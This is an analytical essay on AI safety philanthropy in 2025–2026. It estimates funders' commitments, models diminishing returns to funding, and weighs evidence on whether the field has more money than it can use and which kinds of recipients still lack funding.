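# Funding saturation in AI safety research and its effect on neglected areas of the field

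## Who pays for AI safety research and how much

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially the very capable systems that many researchers expect within years or decades. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Its philanthropic funders expect to commit more than $1.5 billion in 2026. After so much growth, the field may have reached funding saturation, where extra money adds little useful work because something other than money is scarce. The growth also makes it more puzzling that some areas still look neglected, meaning that they get fewer resources than their importance and chances of progress would justify.

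Technical researchers in AI safety look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, to inspect what happens inside them, and to limit the damage when they misbehave. Governance researchers study which laws, company rules and international agreements would help, and advocates take such proposals to legislators and the public. Others train newcomers through programs such as MATS, a fellowship that runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. Much of this work happens in nonprofits, such as the technical lab Redwood Research or Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and some happens in university groups. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, and a few governments run institutes that test advanced models, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known. Philanthropy pays mainly for the nonprofits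 and for part of the university work.

### From donor to grantee

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the largest source of money for AI safety research. Their giving goes through a foundation called Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety by a wide margin. Its grantmakers find, assess and recommend grants. In 2026 two of them, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research to spend on salaries and computing. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one colleague besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

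Other donors use an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for wealthy people and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where part-time recommenders judge the applications. Some funds pool gifts from many donors. Others use regranting, in which individuals receive a budget and make grants on their own judgment. Manifund, a platform where funders and applicants deal with each other in public, runs the best-documented regranting scheme, which is small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million.

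The same money can pass through several of these funders. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes small grants itself. A researcher with a BlueDot grant may well be funded by Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving and then BlueDot. Ignoring these transfers leads to counting the same money twice and overstating the number of independent funders.

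### Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, which probably made it the largest funder in the world at the time. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and support that bring people into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It said it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

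Its leaders do not seem to have expected this. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically during the year, because staff might put their time into starting new organisations that could use more money later.

Much of the increase came from larger grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes both AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. The biggest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. On the public list for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, which omits the Resolution grant, the average grant rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million among the 2026 grants published by November.

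These figures are commitments, which can cover several years. Redwood's $70 million is for two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million renewal is for three. If the funder books each grant in the year it approves it, which is the natural reading, its grantees will spend well under $1 billion of this money in 2026 and will still be spending it in 2028.

The figures also differ in scope. The March letter gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, but these totals cover only the technical AI safety team, not security or fieldbuilding. (The $46 million matches the 2023 figure only by coincidence.) A third figure for 2025, $409 million, comes from adding up two of the organisation's public grant lists. So $157 million, $351 million and $409 million are all defensible figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2025. Comparing the $409 million with the $168 million for 2024 would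 overstate the growth.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, is the fullest public account of the other funders. The table below gives its estimates and the basis for each 2026 figure, which ranges from published grants to little more than a stated ambition.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
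|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its stated plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; over $130M in grants near completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own ceiling, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target; over $60M mobilised by August |
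| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own expectation for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants to November 1, projected to the full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | A €50M pledge spread over three to seven years |
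| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Gifts to November 1, projected to the full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate for a fund still raising money |
| **Sum** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Taken at face value, philanthropic money for AI safety more than tripled in one year. How far should one trust the sums?

Double counting is a minor problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a joint call for proposals worth around $10 million, run by two funders in the table, and both may have counted it. Removing the entire BlueDot, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund rows, along with the joint call and the Lightcone contribution,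 would lower the 2026 sum by $35 million, or about 2 percent. There may be further overlap from Longview, which recommends grants that other people make, but outsiders can't see how much.

A bigger difficulty is that some of these figures include giving outside AI safety. The SFF row counts all of that fund's giving. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by the work they do and put the AI share at about $29 million of $34 million, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and various other causes. Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to classify. Manifund's $250 million is meant to cover the foundation's "AI resilience" program, which includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people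 as well as the safety of models. Much of the foundation's other giving is unrelated to AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for instance, announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in areas such as community services, the arts and local journalism.

The public funding data are also incomplete. By November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the resilience grants it had described in June. Coefficient Giving's database lacked both the Resolution grant and the Redwood grant, and the 2025 total on one of its two lists dropped by $12 million within two weeks as staff re-dated or reclassified grants. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview's 2026 total at roughly $350 million by doubling the first-half rise in the cumulative total on Longview's website. The November edition puts it at $200 million, based on a page that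 Longview has since removed. The Navigation Fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund leaves this out because the money seems never to have materialised.

A more cautious 2026 total would count only $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the amount it said it was finalising, $60 million for Astralis, the amount it had mobilised by August, and $75 million for Longview, the amount it directed across all causes in 2025 and expected to exceed. Removing the double counting as well brings the total to about $1.5 billion. The 2025 total is too low because it omits Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and the Future of Life Institute, which lists eight grants worth $7 million for that year. Growth by a factor of two and a half seems a safe estimate, and a factor of three is quite possible, with most of the increase coming from one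 organisation.

### How few donors stand behind the total

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 sum and 54 percent of the 2026 sum. These figures aren't exactly Moskovitz and Tuna's share, because other donors also give through the organisation. According to the March letter, its 2025 total across all causes was more than $1 billion, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. So Good Ventures supplied roughly four fifths overall. The split for AI alone is not public, so the table below shows one case in which Good Ventures supplied four fifths of the AI funding and another in which it supplied all of it.

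| Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, at four fifths of Coefficient Giving's AI money | $327M (58%) | $834M (45%) |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, at all of it | $409M (72%) | $1,034M (56%) |
| Jaan Tallinn | $35M (6%) | $44M (2%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (13%) |
| All three together | 64–78% | 61–72% |

If all the outside money went to AI, Moskovitz and Tuna's share for 2025 would fall to 37 percent. That is unlikely because Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes.

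The 2026 column includes money that Moskovitz gave by other routes. Until this year, SFF was Tallinn's fund and offered applicants a real alternative to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in its 2026 main round, contributing $29.03 million alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process, also named both men among its first backers, with $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down can now apply to two other funds with different evaluators, but much of their money also comes from Moskovitz. This protects applicants more against the judgment of a single set of evaluators than against a single donor changing his mind.

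Critics of the field have also noted how concentrated its funding is. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that much of the money behind groups calling for strict AI regulation comes from a small circle of donors. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose grantmaking fund collapsed with his exchange FTX in 2022, and puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion. The figures support Weiss-Blatt's claim that funding is concentrated, but they are poor evidence for Sacks's further claim that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 was for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, most of which is not aimed at public opinion.

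New donors have been slow to arrive. The July edition of the bulletin said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. There has been some change since. In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Astralis says it has well over a dozen donors in several countries, with none dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Together, the two account for only about 6 percent of the total in 2026.

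The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI investments, as the OpenAI Foundation plainly is. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn, and its co-founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity, will strengthen this link. A sharp fall in AI valuations would then hit nearly every large funder in the table at once, so having thirteen funders would protect the field much less than if their fortunes were independent.

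### Companies and governments

AI companies pay for a large part of safety research, but their share is the least certain figure in estimates of the field's funding. They seldom publish a safety budget, and it isn't clear what one should include, because the work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

Outsiders have tried two ways to gauge how much companies spend on AI safety research. The first is to count papers. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* measures the share of each company's publications that deal with safety, but acknowledges that the link between this share and what we want to know is dubious. Companies can do safety work without publishing it, and paper counts reveal little about what the research cost. The second is to count safety staff and multiply by the cost of employing them. For 2023, this method gave a combined estimate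 of about $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

Pay alone now makes that estimate far too low. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment in them a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Coefficient Giving says that safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year. If the flight has 300 seats and each person earns $1 million to $3 million, the payroll would be $300 million to $900 million before computing costs, which might be large. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it rests on a columnist's image and a loose remark about pay. It does suggest that companies spend broadly as much on safety as philanthropists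 do, so an amount that is small next to a company's research budget can still be a large share of safety funding.

Companies also give outside researchers some support, often as their own products instead of cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for the company's model-training service. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The donor sets the price of the products it gives, and credits are of little use to a researcher who needs to pay salaries. Manifund leaves the Nvidia pledge out of its totals.

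Public money is easier to find in budgets, at least in Britain. DSIT, the British science ministry, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. At about $1.33 to the pound, the first figure is $88 million, which would have put the institute second in the 2025 funder table, well ahead of Longview. The second is about $80 million, which would rank sixth in 2026. The institute's budget fell from about 16 percent of the philanthropic total to 4 percent, mainly because private donors gave much more. The comparison is rough because the philanthropic figures are grants, while the institute spends much of its money on its own staff and on testing models.

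The United States has no comparable single figure. AI Forge, a joint program of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. Some government programs also include private money. The National Science Foundation's earlier $20 million program on AI safety included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Britain's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million under the AI Security Institute, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

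## How to tell whether a field has more money than it can use

Whether AI safety has too much money depends on the marginal value of money, meaning the good that the next dollar would do. The size of the budget does not show this by itself, whether it is the $9 million of 2017 or $1.5 billion a year. The marginal value can also differ widely from the value of the average dollar. A research group may have used its first $10 million very well but have no good plan for an eleventh million, and its record would then be a poor guide for a donor deciding whether to give more.

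Funders compare marginal value with a funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar they require to make a grant. The bar is above zero because money that one applicant doesn't get can go to another or be saved for next year. An organisation's room for more funding is the additional amount it could spend while still meeting some standard of usefulness, usually a funder's bar. People often leave that standard unstated, and then readers can't tell from a claim like "we could use another $10 million" how useful the extra money would be.

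A field's binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits its output, so adding more of anything else helps little. In a research field, that input may be money, researchers, managers, founders, computing power or people to assess grants. A field is saturated once money is no longer its binding constraint.

### Two models of returns

Suppose that every doubling of a field's spending brings the same gain. Funders pay for the best projects first, so each further project is a little worse than the last. If S is yearly spending, total value is V = k ln S, where k reflects how important the field's problem is and how easy it is to make progress on. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of that curve, k/S, so it halves each time spending doubles. The table uses k = 100, with S in millions of dollars and value in arbitrary units.

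| Yearly spending | Value of extra money, per $1M | Average value so far, per $1M | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 10 | 23 | 69 |
| $100M | 1 | 4.6 | 69 |
| $1,000M | 0.1 | 0.69 | 69 |

At $1 billion in funding, the average million has done seven times as much good as the next million would. A funder can therefore be pleased with a field's results and still be right to give it no more money.

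If the funding bar is 0.2 units per $1 million, the field should grow until k/S equals the bar, which happens at $500 million. At $100 million, the field has room for $400 million more, and at $1 billion it has none. If the funder lowers the bar to 0.05, the field should grow to $2 billion, so at $1 billion it now has room for another $1 billion, even though the field itself hasn't changed.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety rose from about $566 million in 2025 to about $1.5 billion in 2026, so under this model the next dollar would be worth 38 percent of what it was worth a year earlier. S should also include AI companies' spending on safety. If they spend a steady $600 million a year, the figure becomes 56 percent. Both calculations hold k fixed, which is doubtful, because k rises when a problem becomes more urgent or better tools make it easier to study. Coefficient Giving cites the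 possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years as a main reason for spending faster. If k had grown by a factor of 2.65 over the year, the next dollar in the first calculation would be worth as much as before.

If returns to funding are logarithmic, an extra dollar always adds some value, so the field never becomes saturated in the strict sense. It can still reach a point where the funder has better uses for the money elsewhere.

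The opposite assumption is that money and people are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. Suppose a qualified researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing and support, and 1,000 such people are available. Up to $300 million a year, each additional $300,000 employs one more researcher. Beyond that, more money adds no research, though it may raise the pay of the same 1,000 people. An additional researcher would still add a full year of research, since there is money to fund it. In symbols, output is the smaller of M/c and N, where M is annual funding, c is the annual cost of a researcher and N is the number of available researchers.

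Grantmakers also have to place the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams, estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose that donors have $450 million for the field above, and that eight grantmakers can each place $30 million. They place $240 million, which pays for 800 researchers. The other 200 have no funding, while $210 million stays with the donors. Whether the field seems to have too little money or too much will then depend on whether you ask the researchers or the donors.

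AI safety lies somewhere between these models. Money brings people into the field by paying for training, recruitment and salaries that draw them from other jobs, but this takes time. The absorptive capacity of an organisation or area is the speed at which it can turn new money into useful work. A field behaves much as it would under fixed proportions over a few months, and comes closer to logarithmic returns over several years. Spending on computing also increases the amount of money each researcher can use. If AI agents do much of the work and each researcher can make good use of $1 million a year, the 1,000 people in the example can absorb $1 billion instead of $300 million.

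### Signs of saturation

Nobody can directly measure the value of an additional dollar to a field, so observers look for signs of saturation. Each sign below can also have other causes.

| Sign | How saturation would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent funds | Funders run out of work above their bar | Saving for later; too few grantmakers |
| A falling funding bar | The best projects already have money | Growing budgets alone; lighter checks that look like a lower bar |
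| Unfilled posts | People are scarcer than money | Low pay or very selective employers |
| Funders who seek out grantees | Applications don't use up the budget | A wish to fill particular gaps |
| Good applicants turned away | It would not; this is a sign of shortage | One fund's small budget, while other funds have plenty |

Unspent money is the most direct sign that a field has more than it can use, and AI safety has some. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. But he also listed projects that he thought should exist and didn't, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. The unspent money is therefore evidence that the field has too few people to allocate it, a shortage the next section covers, but only weak evidence that good uses have run out.

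Anton Makiievskyi, a donor who paid for the first grant round on the funding platform grantmaking.ai, wrote in July that there seemed to be an excess of funding and not enough great applicants. In the same comment, on the round's launch post, Brooks's *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), he said that some donor would probably fund a good request in full. If he is right, more grantmakers would help much less than Muehlhauser expects, unless they spent their time recruiting new applicants.

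Other funds have had no trouble giving money away. According to Manifund, SFF expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its 2026 main round and ended up recommending $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. These results are evidence against a simple lack of things to fund, but the bar may still have fallen, because evaluators with more money can fund lower-ranked applications. SFF made 115 grants in that round, against 88 in 2025, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to $549,000. Larger grants accounted for a little over half of the growth, and additional recipients accounted for the rest.

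The best evidence about a funding bar comes from a funder that scores its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants to individuals, raised its bar at the end of 2022, when the money available for its causes shrank. Bergal (2023) applied the new bar to the ratings of grants the fund had made earlier that year and found that 28 percent would have failed. Those grants were close enough to the margin that they would not have been funded after the money shrank. Applying a large funder's earlier bar to its grants for 2025 and 2026 would show how many would have failed before the new money arrived.

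The evidence for the current boom is less precise. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post had the impression that AI safety funders were demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. But funders can investigate less without lowering their bar. A funder may approve a grant after two calls instead of ten because it already knows the applicant, and still expect as much good per dollar as before. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets, which implies that its bar is still well above zero. A bar should fall when budgets grow, even with no shortage of people. Under logarithmic returns, a funder that triples a field's spending should accept a third of the old value per dollar.

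Unfilled posts are harder to interpret. Muehlhauser reported that Coefficient Giving often closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that it had extended a deadline because too few people applied. One reader replied angrily that organisations in the field invite doubtful candidates to apply, reject nearly all of them, and then announce a shortage of talent. The reader argued that an employer isn't short of talent if even one qualified person applies and the post stays open for lack of "fit". That goes too far, since a bad hire can do more harm than a vacancy. But vacancies depend on the employer's standards and pay as well as on the supply of people, and the number of vacancies doesn't show which is responsible.

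Another possible sign of excess money is active grantmaking, in which a funder identifies a gap and recruits people to fill it instead of choosing among applications. Coefficient Giving does this with founders through Project Tailwind, a call for new AI safety organisations that offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder with little money might do the same if it cared enough about a gap. Coefficient Giving also often asks its existing grantees how they could spend more on computing and higher salaries, which is stronger evidence because a funder short of money would have no reason to ask. It does this partly to prepare for later donors. Organisations need time to grow, it reasons, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years. Some of today's spending is therefore meant to increase how much money the field can use later, and a low return in 2026 wouldn't show that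 the money was wasted.

### Large grants to research organisations

The strongest case for saturation concerns a small number of organisations that have recently received very large sums.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | A new alignment research organisation |
| Redwood Research | over $70M | Two years of salaries and computing |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Three years, with capacity roughly tripling |
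| Kairos | $50M | Two years of training programs and new projects |
| MATS | nearly $40M | Research fellowships |
| FAR.AI | over $30M | Growth from 15 researchers to more than 30 |

These six recipients account for about $420 million. A funder may make a large grant because it expects even the last dollar to accomplish a lot, so a grant's size doesn't prove saturation. The terms of the grants and the recipients' plans are more informative.

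Resolution was about a month old when its grant became public. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June and compares the $160 million with Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI at its launch as a nonprofit, which were around a quarter as large. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. $108 million of the grant is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. These terms fit the fixed-proportions model. Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for a much larger organisation but doubted whether Resolution could find the people, so it made part of the grant depend on hiring.

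Resolution expects to need even more money later because it plans to spend heavily on computing, both for experiments and for AI systems that do part of the theoretical reasoning. If that works, the same number of researchers could use far more money than in the past, and what looks like saturation in 2026 would partly be a result of how people used to do research. The claim is hard to test because the organisation has barely started.

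Coefficient Giving's renewal for Epoch AI is more than double what it gave the organisation over the previous four years combined. Its annual support has grown by a factor of at least 2.7, while Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. Funding and planned capacity are growing at about the same rate, which would be surprising if most of the extra money were going into higher pay. It will take a year or two to see whether output also grows.

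Kairos (2026), which trains people for careers in AI safety, has gained money faster than staff. It had three employees in January, has 12 now and aims for 18 by the end of the year. Its new grant is worth $25 million a year, or about $1.4 million for each of those 18 people, while its advertised salaries range from $105,000 to $270,000. Most of the money must therefore go to things other than its own payroll, such as workshops, student groups and the new "special projects" team, which has a large starting budget. Kairos agrees with the funders that money is no longer the main problem. In April it had argued that the field lacked generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, and that this shortage was becoming the main limit on the field's ability to absorb large amounts of money.

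FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had the broadest support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal funders, including Schmidt Sciences, SFF and Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI plans to double its research staff within a year, start a technical governance division and take on more than 20 fellows annually. A group with five principal funders and plans this large can't be very short of money, but it may well be short of senior people to supervise its new hires.

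### Acceptance rates

Many small applicants get no funding. Grant programs that publish their numbers have funded around 6 to 8 percent of applications.

| Program | Applications | Funded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, first round | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |
| UK Alignment Project, first cohort | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |
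| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

These low acceptance rates alone are weak evidence that money is short. A program with a fixed budget and a given average grant can fund only a certain number of projects, so its acceptance rate falls as applications rise. The grantmaking.ai round had $1 million to give and gave an average of $30,303, so it could fund only 33 projects whether 100 people applied or 10,000. Scott Alexander's ACX Grants has about the same acceptance rate (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025) and supports work of all kinds, including software that detects fabricated research data. The similar rates don't show that AI safety and the detection of research fraud are equally short of money.

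The number of applications can also jump for reasons unrelated to need. SPAR, a research training program run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many more of them were of lower quality, though strong applications also increased. A program with 500 places would have accepted 21 percent of applications in the earlier round and 8 percent in the latest. AI tools have also made applications easier to write. Max Harms, sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, suspects some applicants just told an AI agent to get money.

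Judging whether a field has more money than it can use requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants were good. The Corrigibility Research Fund is unusually open about this. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts, and helps with, correction by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (Harms, 2026) reports that applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total. The fund could give at most $150,000, and eight applicants shared $132,000. Harms thought that many more were worth funding and named nine of them in the hope that other donors would fund them.

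A companion post, Harms's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), gives the ratings. On first reading, Harms judged about 75 percent of applications not promising, 15 percent promising and 10 percent very promising. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess most of them separately, and looked again wherever it disagreed about whether an applicant was promising. He moved roughly 9 percent of applications down and 4 percent up, leaving about a fifth that he considered promising. Funding all 20 or so at the average request of around $30,000 would have cost about $600,000, four or five times what the fund had, so the fund was short of money by its manager's own standard. The shortfall was less than 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August alone.

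The grantmaking.ai round leads to a similar estimate. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 applications, screened out 143, and placed the remaining 347 in between. If all 33 winners were among the endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Grants were capped at $50,000, so the round could have paid for all of them with at most $2.9 million more. This seems to conflict with Makiievskyi's comment, made a few weeks before the results, that the shortage was of great applicants. Perhaps he had a higher standard than the reviewers did. Or he may have been thinking of the large projects that other donors want, where a lack of founders is a more serious problem.

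Even these estimates may be too high, because an applicant whom one program rejects may succeed at another. Harms told many unsuccessful applicants to try Lightcone Commons, which also imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund. The same project can count as a rejection in three programs' statistics and still be funded by a fourth. Britain's Alignment Project is harder to replace as a source of funding. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the program shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so it turned down about 40 that had passed a serious first screening.

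A field can also be short of people even when funders reject many applications. Harms wanted to fund philosophical work on corrigibility, attempts to define it mathematically, and research on how it bears on the welfare of AI systems. Almost none of the more than 100 applications proposed any of the three. With a larger budget he could have funded more of the proposed projects, but he would still have had to find someone to do the work he most wanted.

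### Why good organisations still have funding gaps

In May 2026, commenters on Muehlhauser's post debated whether AI safety had more money than it could place. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and sometimes evaluates applications for SFF, doubted that so much money had to sit idle. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million in ways that were net positive even on Coefficient Giving's worldview. They were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study and test dangerous behaviour in AI models; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a proof of concept that he hadn't thought through. The extra funding would total $50 million, or 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give that year.

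Alexander also noted that SFF hires evaluators for a month or two, who move millions of dollars to organisations like these because they seem good and underfunded. If this works, he argued, it must be fairly easy, and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, but if it is much harder than it looks, SFF is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be useful and Coefficient Giving could be desperate for grantmakers while these organisations still had unmet needs.

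Muehlhauser wouldn't comment on particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires might still have a funding gap. These reasons have quite different implications for another donor considering filling it.

| Reason for the gap | What is scarce | What another donor's gift would do |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants more varied funders | Money from anyone except Coefficient Giving | Make it less dependent on one source |
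| Its further plans are useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar | Projects good enough for that bar | Some good, though less than the bar requires |
| It found new uses for money soon after its last grant | Grantmakers' time to reassess it | Let it grow before the next review |
| It is waiting for a decision on renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time to reach it | Let it grow while it waits |

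Muehlhauser added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because an organisation might have just won a huge grant that nobody had heard about yet. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind.

The logarithmic model shows that an organisation can be "not short of money" and still able to "use more", even without any delay or disagreement about the facts. Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year, and its next dollar would do 1.2 times as much good as Coefficient Giving's bar requires. Its marginal value falls to the bar when its budget reaches $12 million, so it has room for $2 million more. If a donor gives it another $10 million, every dollar does some good, so Alexander would be right to call the gift net positive. But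 the last $8 million falls below the bar, and Muehlhauser would be right to refuse it. The last dollar does only 0.6 times as much good as the bar requires, and the gift as a whole averages 0.83 times the bar.

"Net positive" is a very low standard, and much of the disagreement, though not all, disappears once both sides use the same standard. Gaps caused by a lack of staff time are real shortages even by Coefficient Giving's own standard, because they include work it would fund if someone had time to look at it. The funder then has more money than it can use while the grantee has too little, as in the example with eight grantmakers.

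Muehlhauser's answer to the dilemma was that SFF and Coefficient Giving do different jobs. SFF responds to applications, while his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which takes much more time and knowledge per grant. He guessed that many of SFF's recipients were existing Coefficient Giving grantees with gaps of the kinds he had listed. He knew things about some others that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would still have funded them. On this account, SFF's quick grants can be good, but creating a missing organisation is better still, so Coefficient Giving can reasonably leave some easy grants to others.

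That reply is coherent, but it partly supports Alexander's point. If good renewals are waiting because staff are busy creating new organisations, the delay is partly a result of how the funder chooses to use its staff. Shorter investigations of well-known grantees would have little downside and would move a lot of money. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, reduced the number of approvals that a typical grant needs and encouraged favoured grantees to ask for more. The $352 million it committed in August suggests that the funder's own procedures had held up some of the money that was idle in May.

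### Established groups, new organisations and individuals

Saturation is best judged separately for different kinds of recipient, because money that is plentiful for one may never reach another. (Areas of work differ too, and the gap is widest for political advocacy, which later sections discuss.)

Established research groups that Coefficient Giving knows and rates highly are probably at or near saturation by its standard. They have large multi-year grants, their funder is asking them to think bigger, and they are hiring as fast as they can. Extra money would still do some good, particularly if spent on computing, and a group with only one big funder may value a dollar from someone else more because it brings independence. But Coefficient Giving doesn't think all organisations should grow, and an established group that it rates less highly may be short of money however much the field as a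 whole receives.

Funding for new organisations depends heavily on who the founder is. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, received approval for $10 million 12 days after first talking to Coefficient Giving about an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Funders have more money than they have founders like Tsimerman or Irving to give it to. Harms's fund gave $20,000 to Principled Agents, a research group recently launched by Rubi Hudson, whose paper on corrigibility Harms greatly admired. The grant was partly meant to signal to larger funders that they should look at the group. Even a known training program can run short. In 2025 Apart Research, which runs research events and helps new researchers publish, appealed for urgent support because its funding was about to end in June, and the Manifund page for the appeal shows $135,000 raised. That was before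 the large funding increases of 2026, so it is weak evidence about conditions now. But a new organisation without a famous founder still has to get a funder's attention before it can benefit from that funder's larger budget.

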